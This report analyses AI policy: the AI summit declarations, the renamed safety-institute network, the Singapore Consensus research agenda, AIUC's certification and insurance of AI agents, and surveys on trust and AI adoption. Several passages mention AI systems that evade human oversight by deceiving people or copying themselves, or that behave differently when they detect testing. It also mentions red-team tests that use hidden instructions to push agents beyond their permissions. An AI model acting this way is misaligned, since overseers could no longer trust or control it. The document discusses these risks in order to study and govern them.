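Developers let British and American officials examine new models before release, but few other governments have that access. Most govern countries that buy AI from American or Chinese companies, and the international AI summits are one of their few chances to discuss its dangers with the American and Chinese governments. There have been four summits, of which only the first had "safety" in its title: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

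### What the governments agreed

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, has the same phrase about control in its preamble, so some of the summit's language seems to have reached a binding law. The trust argument was already in the declaration's first paragraph, where the governments welcomed efforts to build public confidence in AI so that it could "fully realise" its potential.

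At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU treated safety as one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that is more precise about catastrophe than any other summit text. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the ministers' statement. It names models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China did not sign either text.

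Sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, made voluntary promises at the Seoul summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The main promises, according to the law firm Freshfields, were that each company would publish the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, which is a weakness. Still, the AI evaluation group METR lists twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the twelve is Chinese. The summit was not the only push for these policies, since Britain was already encouraging developers to publish them before the Bletchley summit, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

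In Paris the governments made the economic argument in one sentence, declaring that harnessing AI's benefits for economies and societies "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". The full statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) names no way in which AI could cause mass casualties. The only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They acknowledged the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention the thresholds that the ministers had planned. Business Standard noted that Britain and the United States, whose vice-president had warned the summit against excessive regulation, refused to sign.

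*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South. Its seven themes included skills, energy, science and wider access to AI. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), the endorsers call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and economic benefits. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". Governments at Bletchley had thought it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of AI's "potential risks", whereas those in New Delhi thought it important to do so for "the potential security aspects".

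| Summit | Endorsers | Catastrophic risks named | Main promises, all non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; loss of control | Build shared evidence, safety tests and public expertise |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Create a network of institutes; propose risk thresholds before Paris |
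| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Support public-interest AI; study AI's effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | Share tools and successful uses of AI; follow guidance on retraining workers |

The New Delhi figures are from the embassy's list. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 endorsers, two more.

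Governments dropped their common description of the danger between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. This removed no legal obligation, because they had never accepted one, but a common description can be useful to anyone drafting a law, as the phrase in the AI Act suggests.

The change of government in Washington and the hosts' own priorities probably explain the omission better than the growing number of endorsers does. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi text, and any document acceptable to all of them was likely to be vague, but the United States and China had both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening a debate that had concentrated on advanced models' risks through the first three summits. That is true of Bletchley and Seoul, but the Paris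 statement had already dropped those risks a year before India's summit.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council names two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The organisers have brought back the word "safe", but apply it to how people use AI rather than how companies build it.

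### The network that dropped "safety"

The leaders at Seoul also agreed to create a network of safety institutes. The UK government said members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024, at the meeting that Raimondo addressed. Its mission statement, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), commits members to advancing AI safety and suggesting solutions "to minimize harm". NIST, the American standards agency, announced the findings of a first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.

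In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". This explains very little, since rapid development is at least as good a reason to keep "safety" in the name. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from their own institutes' names, and the other members may have wanted a title that Washington would accept. The press release still uses the adoption argument, calling public trust "vital to AI adoption", and Narayan described trust as "a necessity".

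The technical work is harder to classify. In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul, around the time it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says these evaluators help promote "trusted adoption". But the guidance also covers capability elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers who do this badly could approve a model that can help with weapons. Canada's institute, writing alongside the guidance, argued that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking. The network plans to focus next on AI agents.

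So the members still develop methods that are useful against catastrophic risk, but they have not agreed that anyone must use them for that purpose.

### Safety as a development asset

Five months before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek and colleagues tried to persuade countries that mostly adopt foreign technology to take safety more seriously. They wanted India to steer the summit back towards the risks of advanced AI. Their article, for the American think tank Brookings, draws on nuclear history. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues use the plant to illustrate what can happen when a country imports technology and ignores local problems, such as a shortage of engineering capacity or a vulnerable environment. They contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which builds safety standards into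 the training and infrastructure that a country needs for nuclear technology. In their account, the agency treats safety as "a development asset, not an overhead cost".

The comparison works best for expensive public projects. A health ministry might buy an AI system that performs poorly in the local language, then have to abandon it because doctors do not trust it. Testing the system in local hospitals first could save the ministry a lot of money. The ministers at Seoul had made a related point when they asked for testing methods that take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity".

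The comparison is much weaker as an argument about catastrophe. The Bataan reactor never ran, so the project wasted money but could not have caused a meltdown. Wiaterek and colleagues also do not say which local problem stopped the plant, so the example can't show that more safety work would have saved it.

A country with a nuclear plant can choose the site, train the operators and refuse to switch the reactor on. A country that imports AI has no such control over how a foreign model is trained, and banning the model at home would not protect its citizens from a pathogen that someone abroad had made with the model's help. A reactor also costs billions before it produces any electricity, which gives the buyer a strong reason to settle safety questions in advance. AI buyers have less reason to do so, because a company can subscribe to a chatbot today and cancel next month.

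Another difficulty with the analogy is that countries importing AI have no agency like the IAEA to turn to. The renamed network has ten members, only one of them (Kenya) in Africa, and it offers guidance but no programme for building up a country's institutions. An importer could still insist on evidence of safety before buying a model for its public services, and it would have more bargaining power if it did so with other importers.

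Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that neglecting security is expensive, but one of their main figures cannot be right. They put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. That would make the continent's economy worth about $41 billion, far less than Nigeria's alone. If the dollar figure is correct, the share of GDP is well under 1%.

Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge that some communities already trust AI, so distrust is also unlikely to explain low adoption there. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The New Delhi declaration points to more basic obstacles, including a lack of digital infrastructure, affordable connections and skills, which safety testing cannot provide.

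A better argument in the article is that poorer countries have less money to recover from a disaster, and that a small group of powerful states may write the safety rules without them. Both are good reasons, independent of trust, for a country to train its own experts and take part in international negotiations. But the governments in New Delhi accepted the claim that secure AI brings trust and economic benefits, and left out the renewed focus on advanced AI's risks that was supposed to come with it.

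### Singapore's two kinds of safety work

Singapore hosts none of the leading AI developers, and it has made the link between trust and adoption official policy. In 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body that regulates and promotes the digital industry, launched AI Verify, a framework and software that companies can use to test their AI systems against principles such as transparency and fairness. In 2025 the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that were using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

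Both programmes concentrate on AI in use. Singapore's safety institute took the same approach in an article for the international network. The article discusses testing whole systems "as opposed to models" and recommends realistic test environments and representative data. This approach makes sense for a country that imports AI, because it can control how it uses a model but not how the developer trained it. It also means that the tests mostly catch errors such as a chatbot giving the wrong refund policy.

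The Singapore Consensus is much closer to the concerns of people worried about catastrophe. It began with an international meeting of researchers in April 2025, after which the first edition set research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose writing was led by Casper and Mindermann (2026), followed another meeting in May 2026 and added society's resilience as a fourth area. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, though all spoke for themselves rather than their employers.

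Loss of control is more important in the 2026 edition than its page count suggests. Of the 34 pages in the four main chapters, about one is on assessing the risk of losing control and four are on control itself. But Casper and Mindermann describe three groups of research priorities as critical after the past year's developments, and one concerns AI systems that resist oversight or undermine control. They say such behaviour is now a major challenge for safety testing in practice. They want evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

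The Consensus also makes a strong form of the economic argument: uncertainty about safety "is itself holding back adoption". This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which show that revenue from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400% in a year. Casper and Mindermann make a narrower argument that is easier to believe. They say that concerns about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to using AI agents in business, so solving them would be "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". When they explain why research on biological weapons and loss of control matters, they describe the dangers and do not mention adoption. The American Action Plan similarly separated its commercial reasons for testing from its security reasons.

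The two purposes overlap most in a companion report on agents. It recommends ten principles, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs, ensuring people can interrupt it, and keeping a record others can audit. These would reassure a business and also make it harder for a misbehaving agent to escape human control, at least while agents are not capable enough to get around them.

Singapore therefore offers some of the best evidence that a government can both promote AI adoption and support work on catastrophic risk. But the Consensus is a research agenda, which commits nobody to fund or use anything in it, and better research may not be enough. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods and need stronger incentives and accountability. If customers rewarded safety as reliably as the trust argument implies, many developers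 would already have had an incentive to use those methods.

### The report that kept to the danger

The summits' most durable work on catastrophic risk is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second came out in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

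The report covered fewer subjects in its second edition, even as the summits took up more. The first edition had also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues limited the second to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced capabilities, partly because a new United Nations panel would cover broader questions. The second edition has separate chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control, none of which the New Delhi declaration mentions.

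The way the report is organised probably protected it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. A government could not insist on removing a passage it disliked, whereas sceptics on the EU's expert group had reduced that group's passage on long-term risks to a footnote. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so governments can support it without promising to act.

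Bengio and colleagues use the adoption argument briefly, warning in their summary that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption". But they justify the report mainly by the need to understand risks before the evidence is complete, a need that would remain even if every customer trusted AI.

In one of the report's forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to developers' commitments to act when a model reaches them. The declaration from the New Delhi summit, which his government hosted that same month, contains no such thresholds or commitments. Neither it nor the Paris text mentions the report. China is among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is not.

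## Insurance and certification for AI agents

Companies that made promises at the AI summits face no penalty for breaking them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wants to give companies a financial reason to make AI safer. It certifies AI agents and insures against the damage they cause.

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) names Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, as the lead investor and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, as another backer. By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

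Two of the three founders have close ties to people who worry about an AI catastrophe. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was Anthropic's first product hire and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Rajiv Dattani, a former insurance partner at the consultancy McKinsey, was chief operating officer of METR and sits on its board. The third founder, Brandon Wang, had started a consumer underwriting business (underwriting means deciding whether to insure something and at what price).

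In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist says that security "creates confidence that drives adoption and funds progress". Most customers would welcome both adoption and progress, but someone who fears superintelligent AI might not, because faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. Kvist also thinks governments will struggle to keep up with AI, and told Goldman that companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments. That leaves insurance as a third way to influence companies.

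### Fire insurance and crash tests

The founders set out their plan in their main essay, "Underwriting Superintelligence", and Kvist and Dattani discussed it in a podcast interview of the same name on The Cognitive Revolution. Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the historical case for it in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Philadelphia's wooden houses kept burning down in the 1700s, and careless owners did not bear the full cost when a fire spread. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer that improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick.

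Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which certified electrical products. In 1959 they set up an institute that rated how well cars protected people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though it existed for only the last four decades.

Like Peter Kyle in Munich, they conclude that "Progress requires security". They also warn of "an AI Three Mile Island", an accident that could set back AI as the 1979 reactor accident helped set back nuclear power.

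The precedents show insurers making dangerous technology safer, but fires and car crashes were common enough for insurers to learn which houses and cars were dangerous. They have no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks. The law also contributed more than Trout and colleagues suggest when they credit market incentives rather than regulation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927 and that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A body founded by insurers wrote fire codes, which became binding when state and local governments adopted them.

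Trout and colleagues give a more recent example. In late 2023 Microsoft reassured worried customers of its Copilot tools by promising to protect them against copyright claims. Competition led OpenAI, Adobe and others to make similar promises within months, and smaller companies bought insurance so that they could offer the same protection.

Large AI developers promise to cover customers' losses from copyright suits, a protection customers demanded because they expected to be sued. CSIS reports that these promises do not extend to deaths, AI-driven cyberattacks or harm from an agent acting on its own. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability for such harms to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

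### From audit to premium

AIUC's standard for agents is called AIUC-1. Suppose a bank wants to buy a customer-service agent from a start-up but fears that it will leak account details. Goldman and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by a certified company, describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. The bank asks the start-up for evidence that the agent is safe, and for insurance in case it fails.
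2. An outside auditor checks the start-up's safeguards against AIUC-1. AIUC tests the agent itself, trying to make it invent facts, leak data or do things it has no permission to do.
3. The start-up fixes the faults they find.
4. AIUC issues a certificate, and repeats its tests during the year.
5. An insurer uses the results to set the premium, which is the price of cover. A safer agent should cost less to insure, as a car with airbags does.
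6. If the agent still causes a loss, the insurer pays, which gives it a reason to demand better safeguards next time.

The discount for safety is the least certain part. Kvist told Goldman only that agents passing the audit could get better terms. Even without a discount, the start-up would have a reason to fix its faults, because it needs the certificate to win the bank's business. LawAI notes that insurers can also make safety standards a condition of cover, monitor policyholders and refuse some claims.

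In February 2026, AIUC issued what it called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026)).

### What AIUC-1 tests for

In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the response, AIUC's standard has 51 current requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Several call for outside testing every three months. The testers check whether an agent invents facts, produces harmful or off-topic answers, or misuses its tools. They also attack it, for example with hidden instructions.

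AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The seller restricts the agent to approved payment tools, limits its transactions and records what it does. A tester then tries to make it exceed its authority. This test is more useful than asking a retailer's chatbot about its refund policy, because an agent that can move money can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

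Two of the 51 requirements directly concern catastrophic risk. One covers misuse for cyberattacks, and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence AIUC asks for is the model developer's own test results. A start-up that builds a sales agent on another company's model could therefore satisfy these requirements with the developer's report. Monitoring the agent's users for signs of weapons development is optional. Relying on the developer's results is sensible, because a small company could hardly test for biological weapons better than OpenAI or Anthropic. But a buyer may then learn nothing new about these dangers from the certificate.

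None of the requirements in AIUC's standard mentions loss of control, though several would help guard against it. Sellers must stop agents from exceeding their permissions, keep logs, and plan for failures, for instance by being able to freeze the system. However, the requirement to let people intervene while an agent is working is optional, and human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary measure. AIUC was stricter in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it suggested that staff should be able to pause an agent and should test whether this works.

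According to public announcements, at least five companies held the certificate by late November 2026, including ElevenLabs and Fin. Fieldguide (2026) announced that it was the first certified platform for audit and advisory work. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) calls Lovable the first certified coding platform. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine described itself as the first in financial operations. These claims suggest that the certificate is still rare. None of these companies develops the most capable general-purpose models, which are the source of most catastrophic risk.

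### Who checks the certifier?

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser considers these incentives the most important question about the certification. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The company selling an agent also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, so a buyer could assume the certificate covers a product that nobody tested.

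The founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated, so this is a good but incomplete answer. AIUC relies on traditional insurers to back its policies, and the more of each loss those insurers bear, the less AIUC has at stake. The incentive is also weak for losses that the policies do not cover.

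AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly objects to letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and recommends mandatory insurance instead. AIUC conceded part of the problem when it told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that relying on too few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

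Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that in October 2026 AIUC joined the American accountants' body AICPA to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. The AICPA's involvement should make buyers take AIUC's work more seriously, but business risk is a narrower subject than catastrophe.

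### What a £50 million limit leaves out

AIUC said at its launch that its policies would cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. An invented example shows why such a limit matters. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss and a 0.01% chance of causing a £10 billion loss. The insurer will pay at most £50 million for either. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss per year:

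| Event | Yearly chance | Full loss | Full expected loss | Insured expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 1% | £1m | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | £10bn | £1,000,000 | £5,000 |
| Total | | | £1,010,000 | £15,000 |

The insurer needs about £15,000 a year to cover its expected payments, plus something for costs and profit. But the full expected harm from the agent is £1,010,000, so the price reflects only about 1.5% of it.

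The limit also affects which safeguards the seller will pay for. Halving the chance of the ordinary failure would save the insurer £5,000 a year. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save it only £2,500 but would prevent £500,000 of expected harm. A seller who cared only about the premium would pay twice as much for the first safeguard as for the second, even though the second would prevent a hundred times as much expected harm.

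In principle, the seller might itself have to pay for damage above the limit. But a company worth £100 million cannot pay £10 billion, so bankruptcy limits its losses too.

The result depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If its chance were one in a billion each year, its expected annual cost would be £10 and the premium would reflect almost all of the harm. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are that improbable can accept ordinary insurance. But the founders argue that AI holds "great peril", so they need insurance to work for rare and enormous losses too.

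### Insurers are pulling out

AIUC sells cover that many larger insurers are preparing to withdraw. Most existing business policies cover AI by default, because insurers wrote them before generative AI spread. CSIS reports that a news investigation in April 2026 found that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

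CSIS argues that many businesses will not do what they cannot insure, and that AI adoption will "undoubtedly slow" if the exclusions take effect. It cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in which more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. This supports the claim that worry about AI creates demand for assurance. But the slowdown is still a forecast. Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI, and AIG says it has no current plans to use that option.

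Insurers have good reason to worry about AI agents, because thousands of companies now use the same few AI models and a fault in one model could cause losses for every company using it at once. Insurers normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, so that everyone's premiums cover the losses of a few. If 10,000 policyholders each lost £1 million at the same time, insurers would owe £10 billion, even though each claim was well below a £50 million policy limit.

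The insurers also struggle to see how their customers use AI. AIUC's audits could help by showing which tools an agent can use and how it behaves under attack. They are less useful for predicting a fault that appears in every product built on the same model.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

Kvist expects insurance for AI agents to become as common as cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches. Goldman reports that he predicted a $500 billion market by 2030. Cyber insurance is a closer precedent than fire insurance because cyber insurers had to price a fast-changing technology with little data.

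Cyber insurance's record on improving security is disputed, even within the CSIS paper. CSIS writes that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers "discipline risk rather than merely price it". If so, insurers charged for bad security without doing much to improve it. But CSIS also says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice.

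Both could be true if insurers made companies adopt security measures but could not tell how well those measures worked. LawAI describes cyber insurers making extensive assessments before accepting a client, which would encourage companies to prepare but doesn't show that fewer of them were hacked as a result. AIUC has a better chance of finding out whether security measures work than insurers that relied on questionnaires, because it attacks the products itself and keeps retesting them.

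### A backstop for the largest losses

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, under which the government would pay for catastrophic AI losses too large for private insurers. The backstop would have several layers, which Congress would introduce in stages. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers made clear they would not cover nuclear power at a price the industry could afford. Britain and the United States later set up similar schemes for losses from terrorism.

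CSIS also wants a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the data they lack. It wants the government to license the organisations that verify AI systems. The British proposals for state-backed assurance similarly aimed to make outside checks credible enough for a market to grow.

Bengio has also cited nuclear power in calling for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, so that insurers would examine their safety. CSIS thinks the comparison has limits because the nuclear law covers roughly a hundred reactors in known places under a single regulator, whereas companies can put an AI model into thousands of products.

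A government backstop would help the victims of a catastrophe but would not necessarily prevent one. If the government in the invented example covered all losses above £50 million without charge, the premium would stay at £15,000, and the seller would have no new reason to be careful and might become less so. To encourage more care, the government would have to charge for the risk it took on or require safeguards in return.

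AIUC's founders respond to this objection by proposing that private insurers carry the first $10 billion or more of losses before any government pays, so that someone with money at stake has to price most of the danger. Policyholders could also bear part of each loss. In the invented example, the premium for cover of that size would reflect most of the catastrophe's cost. But it is hard to find anyone to provide that much cover. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and even OpenAI reportedly has only up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

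The founders accept that nobody can insure against human extinction. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that nobody would be left to sue. But the founders argue that insurers can price lesser catastrophes by running simulations and attacking models in tests, and that the safeguards insurers then demand would also reduce some of the risk of extinction. This is plausible for safeguards such as strict limits on what an agent can do.

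Setting the price is harder, because an insurer can test whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack but learns much less from tests about how often someone will use it to cause a £10 billion disaster. If the yearly chance in the example were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the full expected loss would fall from £1,010,000 to £110,000, but an insurer would struggle to tell those two agents apart by testing them.

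## The industry claim that trust drives adoption, and the survey evidence

Much of the AI industry, including companies that sell AI and companies that sell ways of checking it, says that customers are holding back because they do not trust the technology. CSIS's forecast that AI adoption will slow if insurers withdraw cover is one version of this claim. In 2025 and 2026, researchers in Britain and Australia asked people and businesses what stopped them from using AI. Distrust ranked first in some of these surveys and near the bottom in others, largely because the researchers asked different groups different questions.

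### Who makes the claim

BSI, a British organisation that publishes standards and certifies companies against them, has called "unsteady trust in AI" a major obstacle to adoption. It said international standards were part of the answer, including ISO 42001, which covers how organisations govern their AI. In BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), the chief executive, Susan Taylor Martin, wrote that trust in AI was "grounded in strong governance". BSI would probably gain certification customers if companies accepted this view.

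SAS, an American company that sells AI software, makes a similar argument. In SAS's *Data and AI Impact* (2026), Bryan Harris, its chief technology officer, wrote that AI would reach its next phase of growth only if everyone could "overcome the trust dilemma". Chris Marshall of the market research firm IDC, whose analysts worked on the study, called this dilemma one of the most consequential barriers to realising AI's potential. But Marshall also reported that 78% of organisations claimed to trust AI fully, while only 40% had invested in making their systems demonstrably trustworthy. If 78% already trust AI fully, distrust cannot be holding most of them back. Marshall's complaint is really that companies trust AI before it deserves trust, and earn less from it as a result. That is a reason to do safety work, but it differs from the industry's usual claim that trust drives adoption.

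Trade bodies tend to want trust in AI without heavy regulation. TechRadar's *SMEs don't want to use AI* quotes Rachel Aldighieri, managing director of the trade body DMA, who wanted industry and government to agree on ethical frameworks to give businesses the confidence to use AI. She supported the government's plans for more regulation but warned that a "stringent regulation-first approach" could stifle innovation.

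Anthropic has linked safety to sales without mentioning trust. According to the website Gaugr, the company said in April 2026 that its eventual goal was "to enable our users to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On this view, a developer must make a powerful model safe before selling it widely, whether or not customers are worried.

### What stops people from using AI

The survey evidence most favourable to the industry's claim comes from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) analyses a poll of 3,727 UK adults that Ipsos conducted for the institute between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Asked about barriers to using generative AI, 38% named a lack of trust in AI content, more than chose any other answer. Data privacy was named by 32% and ethics by 28%, but cost by only 15% and lack of access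 to the tools by 3%.

Gilbert and Zandermann sometimes shorten the top answer to a lack of trust in AI. But the respondents were talking about *content*, and the two researchers attribute the answer mainly to hallucinations. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case has good reason to give this answer, and a more accurate chatbot would satisfy them even if they didn't know whether the model could also help someone make a weapon.

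The 38% also includes people who use AI anyway, as many weekly users were worried about its content. Young adults named distrust of content more often than older people, although they were much more likely to see AI as an opportunity. Gilbert and Zandermann suggest that younger users understand AI's limitations and know how to work around them. Among people over 55, the biggest barrier was a lack of interest. Distrust must therefore keep fewer than 38% of people away from AI, although the poll cannot show how many fewer.

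### What stops firms from using AI

When the British government asked businesses a similar question, distrust ranked much lower. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone between February and May 2025, all with at least five employees. Only 16% used AI, and another 5% planned to. Asked what prevented them from adopting AI, or had in the past, 71% said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked the skills. Ethical concerns came seventh, at 22%.

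Interviewers then asked how significant each barrier was to the firms that had named it. Ethical concerns now came first, with 80% of those firms calling them significant. DSIT put this in its summary, and anyone arguing for safety work could easily quote it. But a nut allergy matters a great deal to the few diners who have one, and it does not explain why most people stay away from a restaurant. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all firms for which each barrier was significant:

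| Barrier | Firms that named it | Of these, called it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Some of the firms in that 18% had overcome their concerns and were already using AI, so the share among non-users could be higher or lower. Non-users made up 84% of all firms, so if every firm with significant ethical concerns was a non-user, the share would be 17.6 ÷ 84, or at most about 21%.

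Most of these firms probably had other reasons as well. Among businesses with no plans to adopt AI, 81% said they had not identified a use for it. Resolving all their ethical concerns would still have left that 81% without a reason to buy AI.

This calculation may understate how much distrust limits adoption. A manager who distrusts AI may never look for a use for it, and the survey would then count them as not having found one. DSIT's list of barriers also had no option for unreliable products. When researchers interviewed 100 of the firms at greater length, "ethical concerns" mostly meant lost jobs and biased hiring, and the firms raised accuracy and data security separately. Firms not using AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they did not understand how it would work in their business.

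But the interviews also contain some of the clearest evidence against the industry's claim. Most businesses said that their doubts about AI had not prevented or delayed their use of it. One tiny retail and distribution business in the West Midlands was using AI even though it told interviewers that AI "gets it wrong quite a lot of times", which caused problems with refunds.

### Why the rankings disagree

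Distrust was also the most common reason Australian businesses gave for not adopting AI. The government's National AI Centre commissions a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized firms. Leaver (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports that between December 2025 and February 2026 about 65% of non-adopters cited distrust of AI's decisions or a strong wish to keep human control. Fewer said that AI was not relevant to their business (54%) or that they did not know how to use it (19%).

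The 65% combines two answers: distrusting AI and preferring to make decisions oneself. A restaurant owner who enjoys choosing the menu may want to keep doing it however good the software becomes. Leaver treats both answers as a lack of trust, and suggests that firms need to know how AI makes decisions and how they can stay in control. This information would help firms that distrust AI, but not an owner who likes making the decisions.

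Firms could also give more than one reason. Since 65% and 54% add up to 119%, at least 19% of non-adopters must have given both. Because 54% said that AI was irrelevant to them, distrust can have been the only serious obstacle for at most 46%. These figures are still far more compatible with the trust argument than the British ones are.

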